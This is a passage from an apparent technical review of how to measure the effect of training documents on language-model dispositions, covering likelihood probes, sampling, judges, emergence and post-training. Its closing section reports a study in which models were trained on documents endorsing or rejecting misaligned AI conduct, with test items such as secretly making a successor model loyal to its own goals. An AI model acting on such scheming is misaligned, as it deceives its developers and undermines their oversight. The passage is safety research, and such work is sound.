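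Raw probabilities may reflect more than a model's judgement. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared two measures of whether models accept general statements, such as "Ducks lay eggs", with people's ratings. The models' written ratings correlated with people's at 0.51 to 0.84, while the probability of the statement's wording correlated at only 0.39 to 0.46. The researchers think this is probably because the probabilities also reflect how common and how long the words are. Comparing a treated model with its control removes these influences if they are the same in both models, but training on documents full of particular words may change them.

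*Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) reports a related result for very small models on multiple-choice tasks. Training a model only on correct answers helped it somewhat to rank them above wrong ones, but much less than training it to tell the two apart. Making good text more probable is a weak way to teach a model to prefer it over the alternative. Documents about good conduct mostly just make good text more probable, unless they also show the bad option and someone rejecting it.

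Familiar wording may explain an early rise, but this is a testable hypothesis that hasn't been proven here for any particular experiment.

### Controls for familiar wording

The table lists five proposed experimental controls for the bookkeeping case. The middle column assumes an extreme case in which the documents changed only how familiar the wording is.

| Control | If only the wording became familiar | If the disposition changed |
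|---|---|---|
| Rewrite both answers in words the documents don't use | The effect mostly disappears | The effect remains |
| Swap the order of the lettered options | The effect may follow the letter | The effect follows the answer |
| Train another model on neutral text with the same vocabulary and phrases | Both models move by similar amounts | The treated model moves further |
| Train another model on documents that mention the behaviour without endorsing it | Both models move by similar amounts | The treated model moves further |
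| Ask about a ledger that has no error | "One entry looks wrong" becomes more likely here too | It becomes more likely mainly when there is an error |

When the model can report an error in several ways, the best score is the sum of the probabilities of those wordings. If y₁ to yₖ are the wordings and none is the beginning of another, then P(y₁ | x) + … + P(yₖ | x) is the probability that the model writes one of them. Moving probability between two of them, such as from "One item seems off" to "One entry looks wrong", leaves the sum unchanged. No list of wordings is complete, so the sum is a lower bound on the probability that the model reports the error, but checking a dozen wordings will catch a shift that would be misread from one wording alone.

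Swapping the options and averaging the two results corrects for a model's preference for a letter. Suppose the letter log-odds are the sum of a preference D for the aligned answer's content and a preference b for whatever is labelled A. The probe then gives D + b when the aligned answer is first and D − b when it is second, so the average is D. In the example above, the letter log-odds were 0.41 with the aligned answer first. If swapping the options gave −0.85, the average would be −0.22, and the apparent preference for reporting the error would have come from the letter A.

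Such biases can be large. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) changed exam questions in several ways and measured how much a model's letter choice varied. They used entropy, which is zero if the choice never changes. For the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, entropy was 0.63 when the question had spelling mistakes and 1.04 when the options were reordered.

Neutral text is harder to get right. Northen and Wang's control corpus left out the ecology, so it can't show how much of an effect comes from ecological vocabulary alone. For the bookkeeping documents, a suitable corpus might be accounting exercises that use "one entry looks wrong" equally often but don't describe what an AI bookkeeper does unasked. If N(d) is the model trained on a dose d of such text, then E(N(d)) − E(C(d)) estimates the effect of familiarity, and E(M(d)) − E(N(d)) is the remainder that can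 be attributed to the disposition. A budget based on a likelihood probe should use the second difference.

Documents that mention the behaviour without endorsing it could describe a survey in which half of the AI bookkeepers reported errors and half stayed silent, with no comment on which was better. This control is the hardest to interpret because description alone can change behaviour. A base model that has learned that AI bookkeepers usually report errors may report one when it continues a text about such a bookkeeper, even if no document praised them for it. The balance between reporting and silence therefore matters as much as the absence of praise. If these documents still change the probe's result as much as the intervention does, sampled replies can help show whether the model's choices also changed.

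### Do models write what their probabilities favour?

Early findings showed that likelihood probes could be poor predictors of a model's written answers. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions. They compared the letter most likely to be the first token of the reply with the choice the model made in its full written answer. For the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the two differed in up to 66% of cases on opinion questions and 51% on exam questions. For the 70-billion-parameter version, they differed in 13% of cases on exam questions.

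The highest-probability letter and the written answer differed partly because the models often began with "Sure" or a refusal instead of a letter. Llama 2 7B refused about half of the opinion questions, and a probe that measures only the letters' probabilities can't detect this. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the instructions included a sample question with the answer "C", the highest-probability letter for the 70-billion-parameter model was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

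*Look at the Text* found that the written answers of Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct disagreed with its first-token probabilities 57% of the time. The model scored 51% on the exam questions when graded on its written answers and 30% when graded on its first-token probabilities. It usually started by repeating the word "Answer:", so the first token didn't show its choice. Its choices were only slightly more stable when measured at the third token.

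Later comparisons found closer agreement. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), Lutz, Sen and colleagues asked OLMo-2-7B-Instruct each of their survey questions 100 times and compared the share of each answer with the probabilities the model assigned. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move along the scale of answers, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The average distance was 0.034, with a spread of 0.025. In the same study, random answers were 0.25 away from those of human respondents. Much of the 0.034 may be chance, because on a two-option question that a model answers evenly, 100 samples would differ from the true probabilities by about 0.04 on average even if the probe were perfect.

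Abassy and colleagues asked six instruction-tuned models to rate general statements on seven scales, and compared the rating each model wrote with the rating that had the highest probability. Agreement varied between models and between questions. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95% to 99% of the statements, depending on the scale. For the 7-billion-parameter instruct version of Olmo 3, the range was 58% to 97%. The 58% came from a scale of 0 to 100, which has many neighbouring answers to choose from.

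These differences are less mysterious than they may seem. At ordinary settings, sampling draws each token from the same probabilities that a probe looks up. If the answer is a single token and the probe looks at the place where the model chooses it, the two can differ only by chance. A larger mismatch therefore means that the probe and the generated answer were not measuring the same event, and this can happen in several ways:

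- Probability outside the options. In the invented example, the letter score of 0.60 describes only the 20% of cases in which the next token is A or B. Researchers should report this total along with the score. It explains much of the 2024 mismatch, but not the low figure for Olmo 3, which put nearly all its probability on valid ratings.
- Answers of several tokens. Suppose a model gives the rating 100 a probability of 0.3, and 70 and 75 a probability of 0.2 each. If it writes numbers digit by digit and always takes the most probable next token, it begins with 7 and never reaches 100, its most probable rating.
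- Small differences in the text. Biderman and colleagues warn that splitting a question and its answer into tokens separately can give a different result from splitting them together, so a stray space may matter. Abassy and colleagues list such differences among the possible causes of their mismatches.
- Temperature. This setting makes sampling more or less adventurous. At a temperature of 0.5, a 60–40 split between two letters becomes about 69–31. Lutz and colleagues adjusted their probabilities for temperature, which probably helped the agreement, as did a fixed format for the reply.
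- Reasoning before the answer. If a model writes out its reasoning r first, the probability of its final answer a is the sum of P(r | x) × P(a | x, r) over all the reasoning it might write. A probe placed directly after the question skips that step. *LUMOS* includes the generated reasoning in the text before scoring the answer.

How well a model's written ratings agree with its probabilities also depends on how agreement is measured. On one scale, Olmo 3 wrote its most probable rating 97% of the time, but its written ratings correlated at only 0.77 with the average rating implied by its probabilities. This can happen when a model writes the same number nearly every time, because its written ratings then leave out most of the variation in its probabilities.

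All four studies used instruction-tuned models, so they don't establish how closely a probe matches sampled text in a base model straight after continued pretraining. That is when a researcher estimating a token budget is most likely to use a probe. Teams can check the match by sampling a hundred replies to a subset of the questions, provided the replies are clear enough to classify.

### The case for using them

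That condition often fails, which is one of the main reasons for using probes. *Look at the Text* explains that researchers first relied on option probabilities partly because base models followed instructions so poorly that their completions were hard to interpret. Such a model may continue a question with three more questions. In Dispatch, a probe comparing the names of the two relevant crews would have given a score even for the dockets where the output was unreadable.

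Probes also take little compute. Sampling 500 replies of 200 tokens requires generating 100,000 tokens for a single question, whereas a probe takes at most one pass per answer. Probes require access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide but anyone training an open model has.

Repeating a likelihood probe gives the same number, apart from tiny hardware rounding differences, so it has no sampling noise. The choice of questions and the training run still introduce uncertainty. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on exam questions while telling it to be various kinds of person. Its scores had an average standard deviation of 0.013 with likelihoods and 0.020 with generated answers. The lower figure is an advantage if the assigned identity has no real effect on ability, as most of the paper's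 results suggest. If identity did affect ability, the lower figure could mean that the probe was missing the effect.

Precision matters most for rare behaviour. If training raises the probability of a harmful answer from 0.1% to 0.4%, the log-odds rise by about 1.4. In 500 samples, a researcher would expect to see the answer less than once before training and about twice after it. They would need more than 4,000 samples from each model to tell the two rates apart reliably. A developer worried about harmful text in the training data can therefore get a warning from a probe at a dose where sampling would show no change.

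Qian and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that probabilities carry more information than counts of correct choices early in training. They followed 26 models with 2 billion parameters each and looked for scores that rose steadily with training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. The probability of the correct answer did better in 93% of its comparisons with other metrics, while accuracy did better in 6%. For three larger models, the figures were 63% and 37%. Small models also did better with full answer texts than with letters, probably because they hadn't yet learned the multiple-choice format.

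The winning metric, however, is the probability of the correct answer without comparison to the alternatives. It is therefore the score most susceptible to familiar wording, and it could also rise steadily in a model that was only learning the vocabulary of its documents. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a set-up can do well on their criteria while measuring something narrow. For a disposition, log-odds over several paraphrases would be somewhat less sensitive but harder to shift with vocabulary alone.

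## Why rates of sampled behaviour give different curves

Sampled behaviour depends on the same probabilities that a likelihood probe measures, but several steps separate those probabilities from a published percentage. The model chooses tokens, and in a long task it may make the same kind of choice many times. A program or another model then reads the output and labels it. Each step changes the shape of the dose-response curve, so a smooth change in the model's probabilities can appear as a gradual rise or as a long flat stretch that ends in a sudden switch.

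### One smooth change, four budgets

In the invented bookkeeping case, suppose the log-odds that a model's summary reports the error in the ledger depend on the dose d:

L(d) = −6 + 2 log₁₀(1 + d / 1 million)

The control's log-odds of reporting the error, L, stay at −6. The probability of a report is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), so the control reports the error in 0.25% of its summaries.

The table shows the log-odds and three kinds of behaviour that follow from them. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. In the last column, the model works through five ledgers, each with an error, and the run counts only if the model reports all five errors. The five decisions are independent and have the same log-odds.

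| Dose (tokens) | Log-odds | Sampled summaries that report the error | Greedy summary | Runs that report all five errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.00 | 0.25% | No report | Under 0.0001% |
| 1 million | −5.40 | 0.45% | No report | Under 0.0001% |
| 10 million | −3.92 | 2.0% | No report | Under 0.0001% |
| 100 million | −1.99 | 12% | No report | 0.0025% |
| 1 billion | 0.00 | 50% | Report | 3.1% |
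| 10 billion | 2.00 | 88% | Report | 53% |

A team could base a budget on any of these columns:

- A rise of 1 in the log-odds needs 2 log₁₀(1 + d / 1 million) = 1. The dose is about 2 million tokens.
- A sampled rate of 10% has log-odds of ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. That is a rise of 3.80, which takes about 79 million tokens.
- The greedy summary changes when the log-odds pass zero. That is a rise of 6, which takes about 1 billion tokens.
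- Reporting all five errors in 10% of runs requires p⁵ = 0.1, so p is 0.63 and the log-odds are 0.54. This takes about 1.9 billion tokens.

The largest budget is about 860 times the smallest, although all four are for the same models. The gap is so wide because the log-odds grow with the logarithm of the dose. Once the dose is well above a million tokens, raising the log-odds by 1 takes about 3.2 times as many tokens, so an endpoint that is a few units higher requires a much larger corpus.

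The sampled budget hardly depends on whether the team subtracts the control. A rate of 10% is 9.75 points above the control's 0.25%, and requiring a 10-point difference raises the budget only from 79 million to 81 million tokens.

How sudden a curve looks also depends on the horizontal axis. On a logarithmic axis, the sampled rate looks flat until about 10 million tokens and then rises steeply. On a linear axis, it rises from the start and gradually flattens, reaching 7% at 50 million tokens, 12% at 100 million and 20% at 200 million. Some changes may look sudden even on a linear axis. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a jump in the words a model produced that didn't appear in its loss curves. The evidence comes from one model with 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time, so it's a weak guide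 to larger models.

### Choosing the tokens

With greedy decoding, a single question can give only two results. The bookkeeping model omits the error from its summary at every dose up to about 1 billion tokens and reports it at every dose above that. A greedy test therefore misses the rise in the reporting rate from 0.25% to just under 50%, and it can't distinguish a model that would report the error 51% of the time from one that would report it 99% of the time.

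A test with many different ledgers gives a smoother greedy curve, because some ledgers start closer to the switch. Suppose the starting log-odds follow a bell curve with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2, and training raises them all equally. A tenth of the ledgers have passed zero once the mean reaches −2.56, at about 51 million tokens. A 10% threshold under greedy decoding now gives a budget of 51 million tokens instead of 1 billion, although the average ledger responds to training as before. The slope of a greedy curve depends on how varied the questions are, so teams with different question sets can get different curves from the same models. The 10% also means something different here, because the model always reports the error in one ledger out of ten and never in the other nine.

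The budget for a given rate depends on the sampling temperature. When a single token settles a choice between two options, sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds by T. For the original ledger, with its starting log-odds of −6, the budget for a 10% rate is 79 million tokens at a temperature of 1, about 280 million at 0.5 and about 600 million at 0.2, and it approaches the greedy budget as the temperature approaches zero. At a temperature of 1.5 the budget falls to about 21 million, but the control then reports the error 1.8% of the time.

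Top-p sampling, a common setting, can by itself create a jump in the measured rate. The model draws only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them to make up a chosen share of the total probability. If that share is 95%, the model never reports the error while the probability of a report is below 5%, which lasts until about 33 million tokens. The measured rate then jumps from zero to 5%, although the underlying probability rose continuously.

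Having several possible wordings for a report can also delay the switch under greedy decoding. Suppose the model can begin a report with any of three equally likely words but has only one way to say that everything balances. Greedy decoding picks the most likely single token, so it chooses a report only when p/3 exceeds 1 − p, which requires p to be above 75%. This raises the budget from 1 billion tokens to about 3.5 billion.

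### Several decisions in one task

An assistant makes many decisions during a long task, and the scoring rule determines how they combine. For the five ledgers, requiring every report gave a budget of 1.9 billion tokens. With twenty ledgers, reaching the same 10% threshold takes about 11 billion tokens. A rule that counts a run if it contains at least one report gives a rate of 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which reaches 10% at 11 million tokens. The average share of errors reported is p, so its budget is 79 million tokens for any number of ledgers.

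Developers have good reasons to use different rules for good and bad behaviour. They may want a bookkeeper that catches every error, but a single act of sabotage is enough to spoil a task. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use an "at least one" rule when estimating whether a deployed model will ever produce dangerous output. If question i has probability pᵢ of producing it, the chance of at least one case in n questions is

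1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A harmful disposition can therefore have a much smaller token budget than a helpful one, even if training changes the probability of each decision by the same amount.

Real decisions are seldom independent. After a model reports one error, that report is in its context when it reaches the next ledger, which probably makes another report more likely. In the extreme case, it reports either all five errors or none. The rate for all five is then p, and the budget falls from 1.9 billion tokens to 79 million. The true budget for a task like this could lie anywhere between those figures, so it can't be calculated from the probability for one decision alone.

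### Reading and judging the output

If a scoring program can read only 80% of the summaries and counts the others as failures, the measured rate is 0.8p. The measured curve can't rise above 80%, and it reaches 10% at about 105 million tokens instead of 79 million. This assumes the readable share is the same at every dose. When the intervention documents also make the output easier to read, as they did in Dispatch, the curve combines the change in format with the change in behaviour.

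Many outputs need a judge, which may be a person, another model or a simple rule. If the judge recognises a share s of the real reports and wrongly flags a share f of the other summaries, then

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose s is 90% and f is 5%. The control's measured rate is then 5.2%, although its true rate is 0.25%, and only about one in 23 of its flagged summaries actually reports the error. False positives also raise the treated model's measured rate, so it reaches 10% at about 40 million tokens, half the dose at which the true rate reaches 10%.

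Subtracting the control removes the head start, but the measured difference is still only 0.85 (s − f) times the true difference. A measured effect of 10 points therefore takes about 100 million tokens, compared with 81 million for a perfect judge. Missed reports matter more in the five-ledger task, because the judge must recognise all five reports. Even a model that reported every error would pass only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

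The subtraction works only if the judge makes the same errors on both models. The training documents may teach the treated model to write in an auditor's style, with phrases such as "subject to review", which a judge could mistake for a report. If the false-flag rate rises from 5% to 12% for the treated model alone, the documents appear to have an effect of about 7 points even if they produce no extra reports. Hand-labelling a sample of outputs from each arm would reveal this.

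Simple rules make such errors easy to see. In one measure, Jones and colleagues count an output as useful instructions for making a dangerous substance if it contains a chosen keyword. This rule would count a refusal that mentions the word and miss instructions that use a synonym. It is quick and consistent, but it measures something slightly different from harm.

### Are sudden jumps artefacts of the score?

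Researchers have argued over a similar problem in studies of larger models' abilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the output. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, accuracy is roughly p^L. As p improves steadily, accuracy stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply. This is the same calculation as in the five-ledger task, and it also assumes independence, though Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens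 aren't really independent.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" compared two ways of scoring OpenAI's GPT-3 family on arithmetic problems. When only a perfect answer counted, performance jumped in the largest models. When the score was the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly. On a larger test, even the smallest models gave perfect answers more often than chance. The original test had been too small to detect their few correct answers.

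Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the claims involved one of two scores. One gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability, much like the greedy summary, and the other requires the output to match the right answer exactly. The jumps for Google's LaMDA models disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

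The dose at which a sampled rate starts to rise sharply therefore need not mark any special event in training. At 1, 10 and 100 million tokens, the bookkeeping model's log-odds are −5.40, −3.92 and −1.99. Repeating the last increase predicts about −0.06 at 1 billion tokens, close to the true value of zero. The greedy summaries at the same three doses are all "no report", so they can't be used to predict the switch. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly treats the dispute as one about predictability, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues don't rule out discontinuous scores. The switch still matters to someone who uses the bookkeeping model with greedy decoding and sees only the summary.

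Smoother scores are not always better. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, objects to scoring arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens. If the right answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, only one token is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. In the bookkeeper example, a similar score would give "The ledger contains no error" nearly full marks because it differs by one word from "The ledger contains an error".

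The survey also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps in BIG-Bench. Their formula divides the total change by the typical change between neighbouring models. For four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, it gives 8.5, which is below the cut-off for emergence despite the jump from 20% to 90%. Some real jumps could therefore be missing from their count.

### Jumps that remain on continuous scores

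Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that a smoother score didn't remove. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and compared their results on twelve tests with their pretraining loss. Performance improved from the beginning on eight tests, but on the other four, which were exam questions and mathematics problems in English and Chinese, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

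For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the comparison with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, and the turning point stayed in the same place. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before that point, but it can improve without a model learning any answers. On four-option questions, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75, and neither uses the question. Du and colleagues therefore treat improvement down to 0.75 as no better than guessing. They suspect that most of the smooth improvement in the LaMDA models was no better than guessing either, but this relies on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled their scores.

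They also object to tracking only the probability of the correct answer, because the probabilities of the wrong answers may rise with it and separate from it only later.

If dispositions behave like these exam scores, a budget may have a real threshold that no change of score can remove. Suppose the bookkeeping model's log-odds stayed at −6 until 50 million tokens and only then began to climb. A pilot study with 20 million tokens would show no change on any score, and extrapolating from it would suggest that the documents don't work. But the loss of 2.2 can't be converted into a number of tokens, because it is averaged over all the general training text, and a few million tokens about bookkeepers would hardly change that average.

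The turning point may partly reflect how long models take to learn the multiple-choice format. But two of the four tests require written solutions to mathematics problems, and performance on those began to improve at about the same loss, so learning the format can't fully explain the turning point.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer another explanation for the jumps. They trained many copies of each model with different random seeds, which determine the starting values of untrained weights and the order of the data. The copies often fell into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. The share of successful copies rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one copy of each size could see a sudden jump from failure to success.

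In one of their experiments, they reset the last attention layer and output layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, then continued pretraining it on news mixed with exam questions. They trained 80 copies of the model on each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most copies scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, one near 0% and the other at 25% or more. With more than 20%, every copy scored around chance or better. The two groups at 10% also appeared in the loss on the correct answers, which is continuous, so a cut-off in the scoring hadn't created them.

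Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to testing disposition, because it measures which of two rules a model applies. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". All the examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order, much as the agreement-only dockets in Dispatch fitted both the Charter and the Coin rule. Other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other. When 10% of these sentences favoured the correct rule, some copies of the model followed it in 80% to 100% of the test cases and others in none. Even when all of these sentences favoured the correct rule, some copies learned the simpler one.

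This matters for budgets because the average rate may not match that of any individual model. The bookkeeping example gives a 12% rate of reports at 100 million tokens. The same average could arise if 13% of training runs produced models that report the error 90% of the time and the rest produced models that hardly ever do. A team that trained one model would then find either a strong disposition or almost none. If it trained three, there would be a 66% chance that all of them hardly ever reported the error. The team could predict little about a new run from a threshold for the average rate, so it would also need a threshold for the share of runs that succeed.

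Clustering may be weaker in ordinary continued pretraining, where every copy starts from the same released weights and no layers are reset. But document order can still differ, and Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which data order contributed as much as the starting weights to differences between runs. Nearly all the Dispatch results come from single runs, so they can't show whether clustering is weaker in this setting.

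The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The experiments concern capabilities, with the partial exception of the one on grammatical rules, so they can't show how often dispositions change suddenly. A model that can't do arithmetic has to acquire the skill, whereas the bookkeeping model can already write a sentence about an error and only has to do so more often. This could make long flat stretches less common for dispositions, but competition between two rules could still produce clusters.

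### Behaviour too rare to count

Small samples can also make a gradual change look sudden, because they give a rate of zero until the behaviour is common enough to appear. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer for large n is

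p ≈ 3/n.

If 100 samples contain no cases, the true rate could still be about 3%. If 10,000 samples contain none, it could still be about 0.03%, or 300 cases per million replies.

For the bookkeeper, a rate of 3% corresponds to about 17 million tokens. A team that sampled 100 summaries and saw no reports couldn't rule out any smaller dose. At 10 million tokens, the model's rate is eight times the control's, but there is still a 14% chance that 100 summaries would contain no report. With 10,000 summaries from each model, the team would expect about 25 reports from the control and 195 from the treated model, so the difference would be easy to detect.

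The samples must also cover enough different situations. Suppose a model always misbehaves on one question in a thousand and never on the others. A test with 1,000 replies to each of ten questions has a 99% chance of missing the misbehaviour, whereas a test with the same number of replies, one to each of 10,000 questions, would almost certainly find it. The 3/n rule applies to the overall rate only if each sample uses a new question drawn from the situations of interest.

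A probability estimate can go below 3/n when the behaviour depends on text that the researcher can identify in advance. If the next token settles the choice, and the researcher can classify the tokens that hold nearly all of the probability, one pass through the model can give a rate of 0.01%. Sampling would take about 30,000 replies without a single case to show that the rate is no higher than that. When the behaviour can take many forms, adding up the probabilities of listed wordings gives only a lower bound, which can prove that a harmful reply is possible but not that the total risk is small.

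Jones and colleagues compared these options for measuring the risk that a model gives dangerous instructions. Computing the probability of one specific harmful answer takes a single pass, but that probability may not match the chance of getting any useful instructions. The probability of a keyword within that answer is just as quick to compute and usually higher, but it matters only if an attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply. Repeated sampling comes closest to measuring that risk, but takes the most compute.

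Exact probabilities still apply only to the questions tested. To estimate the risk from untested ones, Jones and colleagues took the ten most dangerous questions in a small test, fitted a line to how quickly their probabilities rose towards the top of the list, and extended it. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the probability for the most dangerous question among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

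*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) estimates even lower rates in small models. It considers how often a random input makes a chosen token the most probable one, for tokens where this happens between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. One method fits a curve to the raw token scores from ordinary samples and extends it to values too rare to appear in those samples. The researchers checked their estimates against far larger samples, which would take too much compute in most studies of large models.

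Both methods assume that rare cases follow the pattern of less rare ones, and the forecasts by Jones and colleagues also assume that future questions resemble those in the test. Both methods can indicate a risk that ordinary sampling would miss, but they are less suited to setting a budget, which depends on the difference between a treated model and its control. If each forecast can be wrong by a factor of ten, even a fivefold increase in the rate could go unnoticed.

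## How supervised and preference post-training change the estimate

Decoding settings and judges affect the measured rate without changing the model. Post-training does change the model's weights, but because it happens after training on the documents and before the assistant is measured, it is in effect also part of the measurement. It can shrink an effect, erase it, reverse it, or reveal one that earlier tests missed. A token budget measured on the assistant therefore applies only to the post-training recipe used to make that assistant.

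### When post-training keeps the doses in order

Let E₀(d) be the score of the base model trained on dose d, and E₁(d) the score of the assistant made from it. Post-training leaves the ranking of doses unchanged if the same increasing function g links the two scores throughout:

E₁(d) = g(E₀(d)) for every dose d, including zero.

Suppose a model's score after post-training is an increasing function g of its score before. Models then keep their ranking, but the token budget can still change because g alters the size of the effect. If the control scores c before post-training, an effect of t becomes g(c + t) − g(c). A team gets the same budget before and after post-training only if it converts its threshold with this formula.

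The table shows how much this matters by applying four invented recipes to the bookkeeping model from the last section. The model's log-odds of reporting an error start at −6 and rise with the logarithm of the dose. For each recipe, the table gives the dose that raises the reporting rate by 10 percentage points.

| What post-training does to the log-odds | Control's rate of reports | Token budget |
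|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25% | 81 million |
| Removes 30% of the rise caused by the documents | 0.25% | About 540 million |
| Adds 5 for every model | 27% | About 0.7 million |
| Adds 9 for every model | 95% | No dose is enough |

The doses rank in the same order under all four recipes. Adding 5 to the log-odds makes a small effect visible, because a slight further increase changes the rate far more at 27% than at 0.25%. Adding 9 hides the effect again, because the control already reports nearly every error.

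The condition fails when two models have the same score before post-training but different scores after it, because a function gives only one output for each input. This can happen if the effect of post-training depends on something the earlier test didn't measure, such as how many kinds of document the model learned its habit from.

Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation probably affect these differences differently. Supervised fine-tuning pulls every model towards the same example replies. The push on the raw score of the example's next token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A model that gives the token a 10% probability gets nine times the push of one that gives it 90%, so the two should move closer together on any behaviour the examples cover.

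Direct preference optimisation, the usual form of preference training, minimises

loss = −log σ(βΔ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here β is a constant, and Δ is the increase in the log-odds of the better reply over the worse one since this stage began. Δ starts at zero for every model, so the initial push on the log-odds is the same whether a model prefers the worse reply or the better one. This makes differences between models more likely to survive. Both arguments concern behaviour that the post-training data covers, and they give little basis for predicting anything else.

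### Opposite documents, identical post-training

Tice and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of models before and after post-training. They trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of general web text and then on 50 billion tokens of long documents and higher-quality text. In the versions trained on synthetic documents about AI throughout, those documents came to roughly 5.5 billion tokens, spread evenly over the two stages. Each document includes the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative action.

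In one test question, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or appear to comply while making it loyal to the model's own goals. A base model may fail to answer such a question simply because it doesn't know the format, so the team included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in the second stage of training. These questions served part of the same purpose as elicitation fine-tuning in Dispatch, but the model was trained on them before the first measurement.

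The team asked the models every question in eight formats (four wordings, each with the two options in both orders) and averaged the results. With some wordings, the models had strongly favoured whichever option came first, so the team chose wordings that kept this bias small.

The base-model results appear to measure letter probabilities rather than written behaviour. The prompts end with "Answer: (", so the next token is the answer letter. In a separate personality test, according to the appendix, the letter with the highest log-probability counts as the base model's answer. For the misalignment questions, the chart of the base models' bias plots the probability on the first option, while the matching chart for the assistants plots how often they selected it. The scoring may therefore differ slightly between the base models and the assistants.

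All the models then went through the same post-training, which followed the Olmo 3 recipe without its reinforcement learning. They received supervised fine-tuning on about 2.1 million conversations (roughly 4 billion tokens) and then direct preference optimisation. The safety examples in this data did not target the risks in the test questions.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the questions that had matching documents. "Unfiltered" means ordinary training data with no synthetic documents. The last column is for assistants told that they are helpful, honest and harmless.

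| Documents and placement | Document tokens | Base model | Assistant, no system prompt | Assistant, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Aligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned, second stage only | 500 million | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned, continued pretraining | 500 million | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
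| Misaligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned, second stage only | 500 million | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned, continued pretraining | 500 million | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

The effect of aligned documents shrank after post-training but clearly survived. With documents throughout, the gap to the unfiltered model fell from 35.5 points to 21.7, partly because the unfiltered model improved and partly because the treated model got worse. The model with aligned documents in continued pretraining got much worse, from 0.9% to 15.2%. Post-training seems to have moved the extreme scores towards the middle, as one would expect from training all the models on the same replies.

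The prompt accounts for some of these changes. The base-model prompts began by telling the model that it was an AI, but the assistants with no system prompt weren't told this. When the assistants were told "You are an AI assistant", the unfiltered one chose the misaligned action 41.0% of the time, and the one with aligned documents throughout did so 12.4% of the time. Adding that sentence widens the gap from 21.7 points to 28.6, so whether these documents meet a 25-point threshold after post-training depends on whether the prompt includes it.

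For one set of documents, post-training reversed the effect. The base model trained with misaligned documents throughout was 6 points worse than the unfiltered base model, but the assistant made from it was 8 points better than the unfiltered assistant. Under the other system prompts, its lead was larger, up to 16 points. On the questions without matching documents, both base models scored 40%, and the assistants scored 19.0% and 29.2%.

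Text about misbehaving AI may still be harmful after a model has gone through post-training. A much smaller dose of the same kind of documents, added late, left the assistants 10 or 11 points worse than the unfiltered one. If we compared only the doses and ignored when the documents were added, 500 million tokens would look harmful and 5.5 billion beneficial.

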